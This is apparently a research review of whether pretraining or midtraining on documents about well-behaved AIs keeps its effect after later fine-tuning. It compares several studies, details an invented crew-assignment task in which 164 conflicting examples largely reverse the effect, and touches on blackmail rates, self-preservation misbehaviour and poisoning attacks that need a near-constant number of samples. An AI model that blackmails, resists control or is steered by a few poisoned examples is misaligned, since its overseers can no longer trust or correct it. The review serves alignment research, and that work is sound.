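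If there is no difference after follow-on training, the training may have erased it, or the documents may never have affected that behaviour. Finding out requires a score on the same test from before the follow-on training. This is difficult to get for agent tests because a model fresh from pretraining can't reliably use tools. Anthropic's method of first fine-tuning each snapshot on general chats and agent tasks is a practical way around this.

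### Why the three studies may disagree

| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Haiku-class | similar to o4-mini |
| Documents | AIs behaving well in risky situations | Claude's constitution | a sample of Tice and colleagues' documents |
| Follow-on training | general chats, then preference pairs | reinforcement learning for harmlessness | reasoning, mathematics and coding |
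| Safety data in follow-on training | yes, mostly about misuse | yes | no |
| Test least like the documents | two-option questions with no matching documents | agents under pressure | agents under pressure |
| Did the lead last? | yes | yes | only on two-option questions |

Much of the difference between Tice and colleagues' result and OpenAI's comes from how closely the documents matched the test. Tice and colleagues generated their documents from the test questions, an average of about 2,800 about aligned AIs per question. On those questions, both studies found an effect in the same direction. OpenAI's disappointing results came from tests that Tice and colleagues' small models could not have attempted.

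The type of document might explain why Anthropic found a lasting lead on agent tests and OpenAI didn't. Anthropic's documents describe one named character, Claude, which the later training continues to develop. When a model is acting as Claude, it may apply a description of Claude more easily than stories about other AIs. Distance doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

The safety data in the follow-on training is another possible cause. Kutasov and colleagues say that the documents and reinforcement learning reinforced each other, so OpenAI's documents may have had nothing to reinforce. Tice and colleagues' results give this explanation little support, because safety data in post-training helped their control model much more than it helped the model trained on documents. But that data was mostly about misuse, so it may have been the wrong kind to reinforce the documents.

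Model size is harder to assess, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how large its models were. A larger model might need more documents, and OpenAI suggests that its 340 million tokens of documents may not have been enough. Dose is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Tice and colleagues' short extra stage used only 500 million tokens and worked well on their questions.

The easiest way to separate some of these causes would be to give OpenAI's three models the same harmlessness training after their reasoning training. If the model trained on aligned documents then did better than the other two on agent tests, the missing safety data would be a likely cause. If all three improved equally, the documents would be the more likely cause.

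### A control that reads about the same topic

Training on documents about well-behaved AIs exposes the model to a lot of text about AI safety, as well as to descriptions of good conduct. OpenAI suspects that exposure to the topic may help by itself.

Tice and colleagues' results partly support this. After post-training, models with no added documents chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 21% for models trained on documents about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining and 9% for models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. The documents about misbehaving AIs therefore produced about half the 25-point benefit of those about well-behaved AIs. But documents on the topic don't always help, since models that got the ones about misbehaving AIs only late in training chose the misaligned action 42% to 43% of the time, more often than models with no added documents.

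Documents about bad behaviour aren't a neutral control, since they could teach the behaviour or make it easier for later training to correct. A better control would describe the same situations without saying what the AI did. For example, an article could explain that an AI monitor found a security flaw in another AI's code and discuss the options for reporting it, but leave out which one the monitor chose. The same model should write the control documents, in the same style and with the same number of tokens as the alignment documents. Lowet and Kurzeja's handbook on careful work matched how the alignment documents were made, but not their topic.

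An invented example shows how this control could change a persistence result. Suppose the blackmail rate is 40% with no documents, 28% with neutral documents about AI safety and 16% with documents about good conduct. After coding training, the rates are 40%, 30% and 26%. The total benefit has fallen from 24 points to 14, so 58% remains. The benefit of reading about the topic has fallen only from 12 points to 10, but the benefit of the good examples has fallen from 12 to 4. Without the neutral documents, a developer would not discover that the good examples had lost two thirds of their effect.

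The same control would help account for a model recognizing that it is being tested. OpenAI raises the possibility that documents about misaligned or aligned AIs make a model more aware that someone is evaluating it. Neutral documents about the same situations should raise that awareness by a similar amount, so any remaining difference would more likely come from the aligned or misaligned conduct in the other documents.

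Adding follow-on training to a full dose-response study multiplies the compute required, because every dose needs it. Plaut's 480 runs took roughly 20 GPU-hours each, or 400 GPU-days in total. To use less compute, a study can measure both curves before the follow-on training, then apply it only to the controls and the doses on either side of the target. If the efficiency ratio at the target changes substantially, the original curves are a poor guide to the finished model.

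## How little conflicting data reverses the effect

Most of the follow-on training described so far, including that of Tice and colleagues, was neutral or agreed with the alignment data. Baines and colleagues instead made a small part of the later training teach the opposite of what the model read in midtraining. On their largest model, 164 conflicting examples undid most of the effect of 190 million tokens of documents.

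### An invented shipping office

The main experiment uses a task named Dispatch, set in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading runs to ships' crews. Each prompt describes one or more runs and lists the crews available, with their skills, work records and prices. A clerk can choose a crew on either of two motives:

- **Profit:** pick the crew with the lowest total price.
- **Charter:** follow a set of rules that never mentions cost. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has done fewer than three runs that week and holds any specialty the run needs. Among those that qualify, the run goes to the crew with the fewest runs that year, and three more rules settle any ties.

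The team could set the prices freely, so it could write cases where the two motives lead to the same crew and cases where they don't. In one published example, a run needs a skill of 4. Kest is the only crew skilled enough and also the cheapest, at 405 coins, while the next cheapest costs 510. The training answer is one line assigning the run to Kest, which fits both motives equally well.

The training had three stages:

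1. Midtraining on documents about AI clerks who follow the Charter, or about clerks who maximise profit, mixed half and half with replay data. A control model read only replay data, with the same total number of tokens.
2. Instruction tuning on about 100 million tokens of general chats.
3. Fine-tuning on 8,192 crew assignments, in two passes. In the ambiguous version, both motives give the same answer in every example.

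The team then tested each model on 3,000 assignments where the motives lead to different choices of crew. On average, the crew that the Charter favours cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one.

### What 164 examples did

After ambiguous fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) followed the Charter 90% of the time if it had been given the Charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had been given the profit documents. The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases where the motives conflict and the answer follows one of them.

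| Fine-tuning data | Charter documents | Control | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% Charter, 7% profit | 37% Charter, 55% profit | 5% Charter, 92% profit |
| 2% favour profit | 13% Charter, 82% profit | 5% Charter, 92% profit | 0% Charter, 62% profit |
| 2% favour the Charter | 92% Charter, 5% profit | 77% Charter, 9% profit | 38% Charter, 46% profit |

The remaining answers chose another crew or were unreadable. For the model with profit documents and profit examples, 38% of answers were unreadable, so its 62% doesn't show that its preference for profit had weakened.

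The 164 profit examples cut Charter-following from 90% to 13%. In the opposite test, 164 Charter examples cut profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. The model trained on profit documents still chose profit more often than the Charter, although Baines and colleagues describe the results as a reversal in both directions.

Even without documents to oppose, the conflicting examples changed the control model's Charter-following from 37% to 5% with profit examples and 77% with Charter examples. The share of the gap that remains, a measure from the previous section, takes this into account. The Charter documents raised Charter-following by 53 points over the control with ambiguous fine-tuning, but by only 8 points with profit examples mixed in, so 15% of the gap remained. The profit documents raised profit-seeking by 37 points with or without Charter examples mixed in, so all of the gap remained. The share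 that remained therefore depended on the motive, even with the same base model and equal doses of documents and conflicting examples.

The 164 profit examples also made the model with Charter documents more sensitive to price. It chose the Charter's crew less and less often as that crew became more expensive, whereas after ambiguous fine-tuning it kept choosing that crew as the price rose.

### More documents and other model sizes

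Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on three sizes of Gemma 3 and with different doses of documents. The table shows how often models with Charter documents followed the Charter, with the matching control's rate in brackets.

| Model | Document tokens | All ambiguous | 2% favour profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 50 million | 12% (9%) | 12% (12%) |
| Gemma 12B | 1 million | 18% (21%) | 7% (9%) |
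| Gemma 12B | 50 million | 65% (22%) | 9% (8%) |
| Gemma 27B | 5 million | 48% (40%) | 5% (4%) |
| Gemma 27B | 190 million | 75% (43%) | 5% (10%) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% (37%) | 13% (5%) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% (no control) | 17% (no control) |

More documents made the two larger Gemma models follow the Charter more often after ambiguous fine-tuning, but gave almost no protection against the profit examples. On GLM, five times as many document tokens raised the final rate only from 13% to 17%.

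No dose of documents changed what the 4-billion-parameter Gemma did after ambiguous fine-tuning. The model could learn the task, since it followed the Charter 95% of the time when every example favoured the Charter. The documents may also have had some effect, because with 164 Charter examples, the model trained on 50 million tokens of Charter documents followed the Charter 26% of the time, against 11% for its control.

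The only clear resistance came from GLM trained on 190 million tokens of profit documents. It still chose profit 46% of the time after the Charter examples, compared with 9% for the control. With 20 million tokens and a slightly different recipe, the rates were 11% and 10%. Resistance may need a large dose. The team couldn't check whether it keeps growing with dose, because they trained their billion-token model only on Charter documents.

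Nearly every cell is based on a single training run. The four Gemma 27B controls, which differ only in the amount of replay data in their training, followed the Charter between 26% and 43% of the time after the same ambiguous fine-tuning. That much variation could hide a small effect of the documents, such as the 8-point gap at 5 million tokens, but it can't explain a fall from 90% to 13%.

### One dose in several units

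The paper gives the size of the conflicting data, which is 2% of the fine-tuning data, as 45,000 tokens in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in a third. The examples are 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so 164 of them should contain between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens. The figures may differ partly because some count one pass over the data and others count two.

The fine-tuning computes the loss only on the assistant's answer, which makes up about 2% of each example, so the 164 examples supply somewhere between 900 and 3,600 loss tokens. The table compares the conflicting data with the documents, assuming that midtraining computes the loss on all document text.

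| Unit | Charter documents | Conflicting examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct documents or examples | 47,633 | 164 | 290 |
| Tokens | 190 million | 45,000 to 180,000 | 1,100 to 4,200 |
| Loss tokens | 190 million | 900 to 3,600 | 53,000 to 211,000 |

"A few hundred times as much" and "two hundred thousand times as much" both accurately describe the same experiment. The 190 million tokens come from four passes over about 47.5 million tokens of distinct text.

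Unlike these comparisons, the Gemma 12B results allow an efficiency ratio, because the documents and the examples produced the same response. Training on 50 million tokens of Charter documents raised Charter-following from the control's 22% to 65%, and so did adding 164 Charter examples to the control's fine-tuning. At that response, the examples were about 280 to 1,100 times as efficient in tokens as the documents. They had a large advantage, though, because they showed the tested task in the tested format. A line assigning a run to Kest is unlikely to change a model's behavior elsewhere.

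### Rules that no demonstration covered

Developers use documents partly to cover situations that their demonstrations miss. In the team's test of this, the fine-tuning examples all favoured the Charter, but none depended on two of its seven rules: the weekly limit and a tie-breaking rule that favours crews with more deferrals that quarter.

Models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly with or without the documents. For the other two rules, the documents greatly increased compliance only in GLM, but still only to 53%, which is too low to be reliable.

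Part of the gain came from worked examples in the documents. About half the documents contained a case worked through to a decision, while the rest only described the practice. The gain shrank on both models when descriptions replaced the worked examples of the two missing rules. The paper reports reductions "by a factor of" 0.73 on GLM and 0.35 on Gemma 27B, which could mean the share of the gain that was lost or the share that was kept.

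A test on Gemma 12B is easier to interpret. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model followed the Charter 65% of the time when the documents included worked examples of the rules, and 37% when the examples were removed for every rule. The control followed it 22% of the time, so the worked examples accounted for about two thirds of the documents' effect.

The team found a further problem in tests with an invented programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and the @ sign multiplies nested lists. The documents described eight rules that the team tested, but the fine-tuning solutions used only four of them. The table shows how often models used the other four on problems that required them.

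| Model | Document tokens | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 22 million | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 31B | 56 million | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 200 million | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The solutions never used the missing rules, but they probably didn't break them either, since they ran without errors or warnings. Leaving a rule out of the later training was apparently enough to weaken it, and a larger dose of that training weakened it more.

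A test of whether the code worked would have missed this. The models solved more problems after fine-tuning, including ones whose reference solutions used the missing rules. They solved those without the rules, for instance by multiplying lists step by step instead of using the @ sign.

### Reinforcement learning without conflicting examples

In another version of Dispatch, the team replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments. They started with a finished assistant, Gemma 4 26B, and added the weight changes that training on the documents had produced in the pretrained version.

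With supervised fine-tuning, the documents raised Charter-following by 34 points according to the paper's main text, or by 20 according to its full results table. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points, and every model ended up choosing profit in a small majority of cases. When the model could reason first, the documents gave it a moderate advantage that shrank slightly during training. It often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, but still picked the cheapest crew.

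Both motives earned full reward, so this training did not favour profit. The model already leaned towards profit without documents, and reinforcement learning may have strengthened whichever habit earned reward most easily. Similarly, OpenAI's documents made little difference on agent tests after reasoning training.

### Forgetting or tie-breaking

The models retained their knowledge of the Charter. Baines and colleagues questioned two GLM models trained on Charter documents, one fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples and the other with the 164 profit examples. Both did about equally well on a quiz about the seven rules. They were also about equally likely to recite the rules when asked how they would choose a crew, to apply them to unrelated questions, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses, and to claim to prefer rules over profit. The models differed only in their assignments,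 so an evaluation made up of conversations would have missed the difference.

More plausibly, the documents acted as a tie-breaker. The ambiguous examples contain no information about which motive is right, so even a slight preference from midtraining can determine what the model learns from them. The 164 conflicting examples were the only ones that distinguished the motives, and all of them favoured profit. A person learning the job from those examples might reasonably conclude that the employer wanted the cheapest crew.

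A simple model of learning from evidence makes this more precise. Let the odds be the rate of Charter choices divided by the rate of profit choices. Then:

- log odds after fine-tuning = log odds from midtraining + n × w

Here n is the number of conflicting examples and w is the evidence from each one, negative if it favours profit. Ambiguous examples add zero. On GLM, the odds changed by a factor of about 81, from 90:7 to 13:82. If 164 examples contributed equally to that change, each would need to shift the odds by less than 3%.

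Conflicting data has also corrected wrongly learned goals in reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained on game levels with a coin always at the far end learned to run to the end and ignore the coin. The more often training placed the coin somewhere else, the less often the agent made this mistake. In Dispatch, 164 Charter examples raised Charter-following from 12% to 78% in the Gemma 27B model trained on 190 million tokens of profit documents. OpenAI also found that a little further fine-tuning can reverse emergent misalignment, even when the new data is unrelated to the original harmful data.

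The formula also implies that if midtraining gives one motive a fixed advantage, the conflicting examples should shift the odds by the same factor whether or not the model was trained on documents. The table shows a test of this on the models with 190 million document tokens.

| Model and documents | Conflicting examples | Shift in odds with documents | Shift in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, Charter | profit | 81-fold | 12-fold |
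| GLM, profit | Charter | 15-fold | 13-fold |
| Gemma 27B, Charter | profit | 70-fold | 8-fold |
| Gemma 27B, profit | Charter | 32-fold | 8-fold |

Only the result for GLM with profit documents fits a fixed head start. In the other three cases, the odds shifted much further in the model with documents than in the model without them, so the head start shrank. This is closer to a strict tie-breaker, which matters only while the other evidence is even. The factors are rough because small errors in rates near 5% change the odds a lot.

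Two further results fit the tie-breaker idea less well. The team fine-tuned GLM on a mix with 80% ambiguous examples, 10% favouring the Charter and 10% favouring profit. The two opposing sets should cancel out, leaving the documents to determine the model's behaviour, but this mix removed most of the documents' benefit. Contradictory answers may teach a model to look for some other pattern, such as the size of the price difference.

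The other result is that a prompt naming the Charter and telling Gemma 27B to follow it did not noticeably increase Charter-following, whereas a prompt listing the rules in full did. If the model had merely lacked a reason to prefer the Charter, the first prompt should have helped. The model may have been unable to apply the rules from memory while working on an assignment, even if it could recite them in conversation.

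### When most examples support the documents

In Dispatch, 98% of the fine-tuning examples were neutral between the two motives. Most developers would write demonstrations that support their documents, and the team also tested that case using Li and colleagues' documents about self-preservation. Claude wrote a misaligned answer to each demonstration prompt, and the team replaced some of the original answers with these.

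On Qwen2.5-32B, the documents still reduced misalignment when 2% of the training answers, about 200, were misaligned. With no misaligned answers, the misalignment rate was 6% with documents and 44% without. With 2%, the rates were 31% and 65%. The gap shrank from 38 points to 34, so about 90% of it remained, compared with 15% for the Charter documents in Dispatch.

The 200 conflicting answers still made the model with documents about five times as likely to misbehave. When 20% of the answers were misaligned, its misbehavior rate reached 67%, the same as before any alignment training. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and returned to its starting rate only at 80%.

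### An artificial task and a light recipe

Dispatch may make documents look weaker than they would be in a real product. Its rules about deferrals and registry ranks have no support elsewhere in a model's training, while honesty and respect for human control appear throughout pretraining and again in safety training. The instruction tuning used about a tenth of the tokens in the full recipe it came from and left out preference and reasoning training. The final answers were assignments without reasons, though adding sentences in the Charter's spirit made little difference in a test on Gemma 12B.

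But the invented rules faced less competition from other learned habits than real values do. A real agent has also learned to finish tasks and please users, and those habits could strengthen the effect of any examples that reward cutting corners. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that leading AI companies probably have better methods than the public ones used in the study. Testing those methods would require the companies to publish them.

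### Count or share

The conflicting data consisted of 164 examples, or 2% of the total, and the experiment can't show whether the count or the share mattered. A developer who plans to fine-tune on a million examples needs to know which, because 164 conflicting examples could still do serious damage if the count matters, but it would take 20,000 if the share does.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that whether a model picked up a hidden behaviour depended mainly on the number of harmful examples rather than their percentage of the training data, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

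Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found the opposite for facts. They trained small models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, a 70-million-parameter model memorized almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Above roughly 30%, its recall rose steadily. They attribute this to limited capacity, since a small model lowers its loss more by learning about common web text than about rare biographies. The threshold was lower for larger models.

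Choosing the cheapest crew takes far less capacity than memorising hundreds of thousands of biographies, and the ambiguous examples in Dispatch don't oppose that choice. The effect in Dispatch therefore seems more likely to depend on the number of conflicting examples than on their share of the data. Their share may matter more in the Qwen experiment, where the good demonstrations oppose the misaligned ones.

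The dose also depends on the number of passes over the data. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), accuracy on rare examples that broke the usual pattern levelled off around the tenth pass, compared with the fifth for examples overall. Dispatch used two passes, so more training on the same data might have made the 164 examples more effective. With 32 examples per batch, random shuffling would put at least one conflicting example in nearly half of the 512 training steps, so these examples appeared often despite their small share of the data.

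Five fine-tuning runs from one midtrained model could separate count from share:

| Total examples | Same count | Same share |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 164 (8%) | 41 (2%) |
| 8,192 | 164 (2%) | 164 (2%) |
| 32,768 | 164 (0.5%) | 655 (2%) |

If the number of conflicting examples matters, Charter-following should be about equal down the middle column and fall down the last one. If their share matters, Charter-following should rise down the middle column and stay level down the last. Each dataset size also needs a run without conflicting examples, and each run needs several seeds. A few smaller doses, such as 10, 20 and 80 conflicting examples, would show where the reversal begins, since the full results table has no doses between zero and 164. The team fine-tuned each Gemma model on a single GPU, so the whole set would take little compute.

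A further set of runs could measure how many demonstrations have the same effect as the documents. Researchers would keep the 164 profit examples and add Charter examples to the control model's fine-tuning data until that model followed the Charter as often as the model with documents. If 20 were enough, 190 million tokens of documents would have the same effect as 20 demonstrations on this task. Repeating the measurement on a task that the demonstrations don't cover would show whether it takes more of them to match the documents there.
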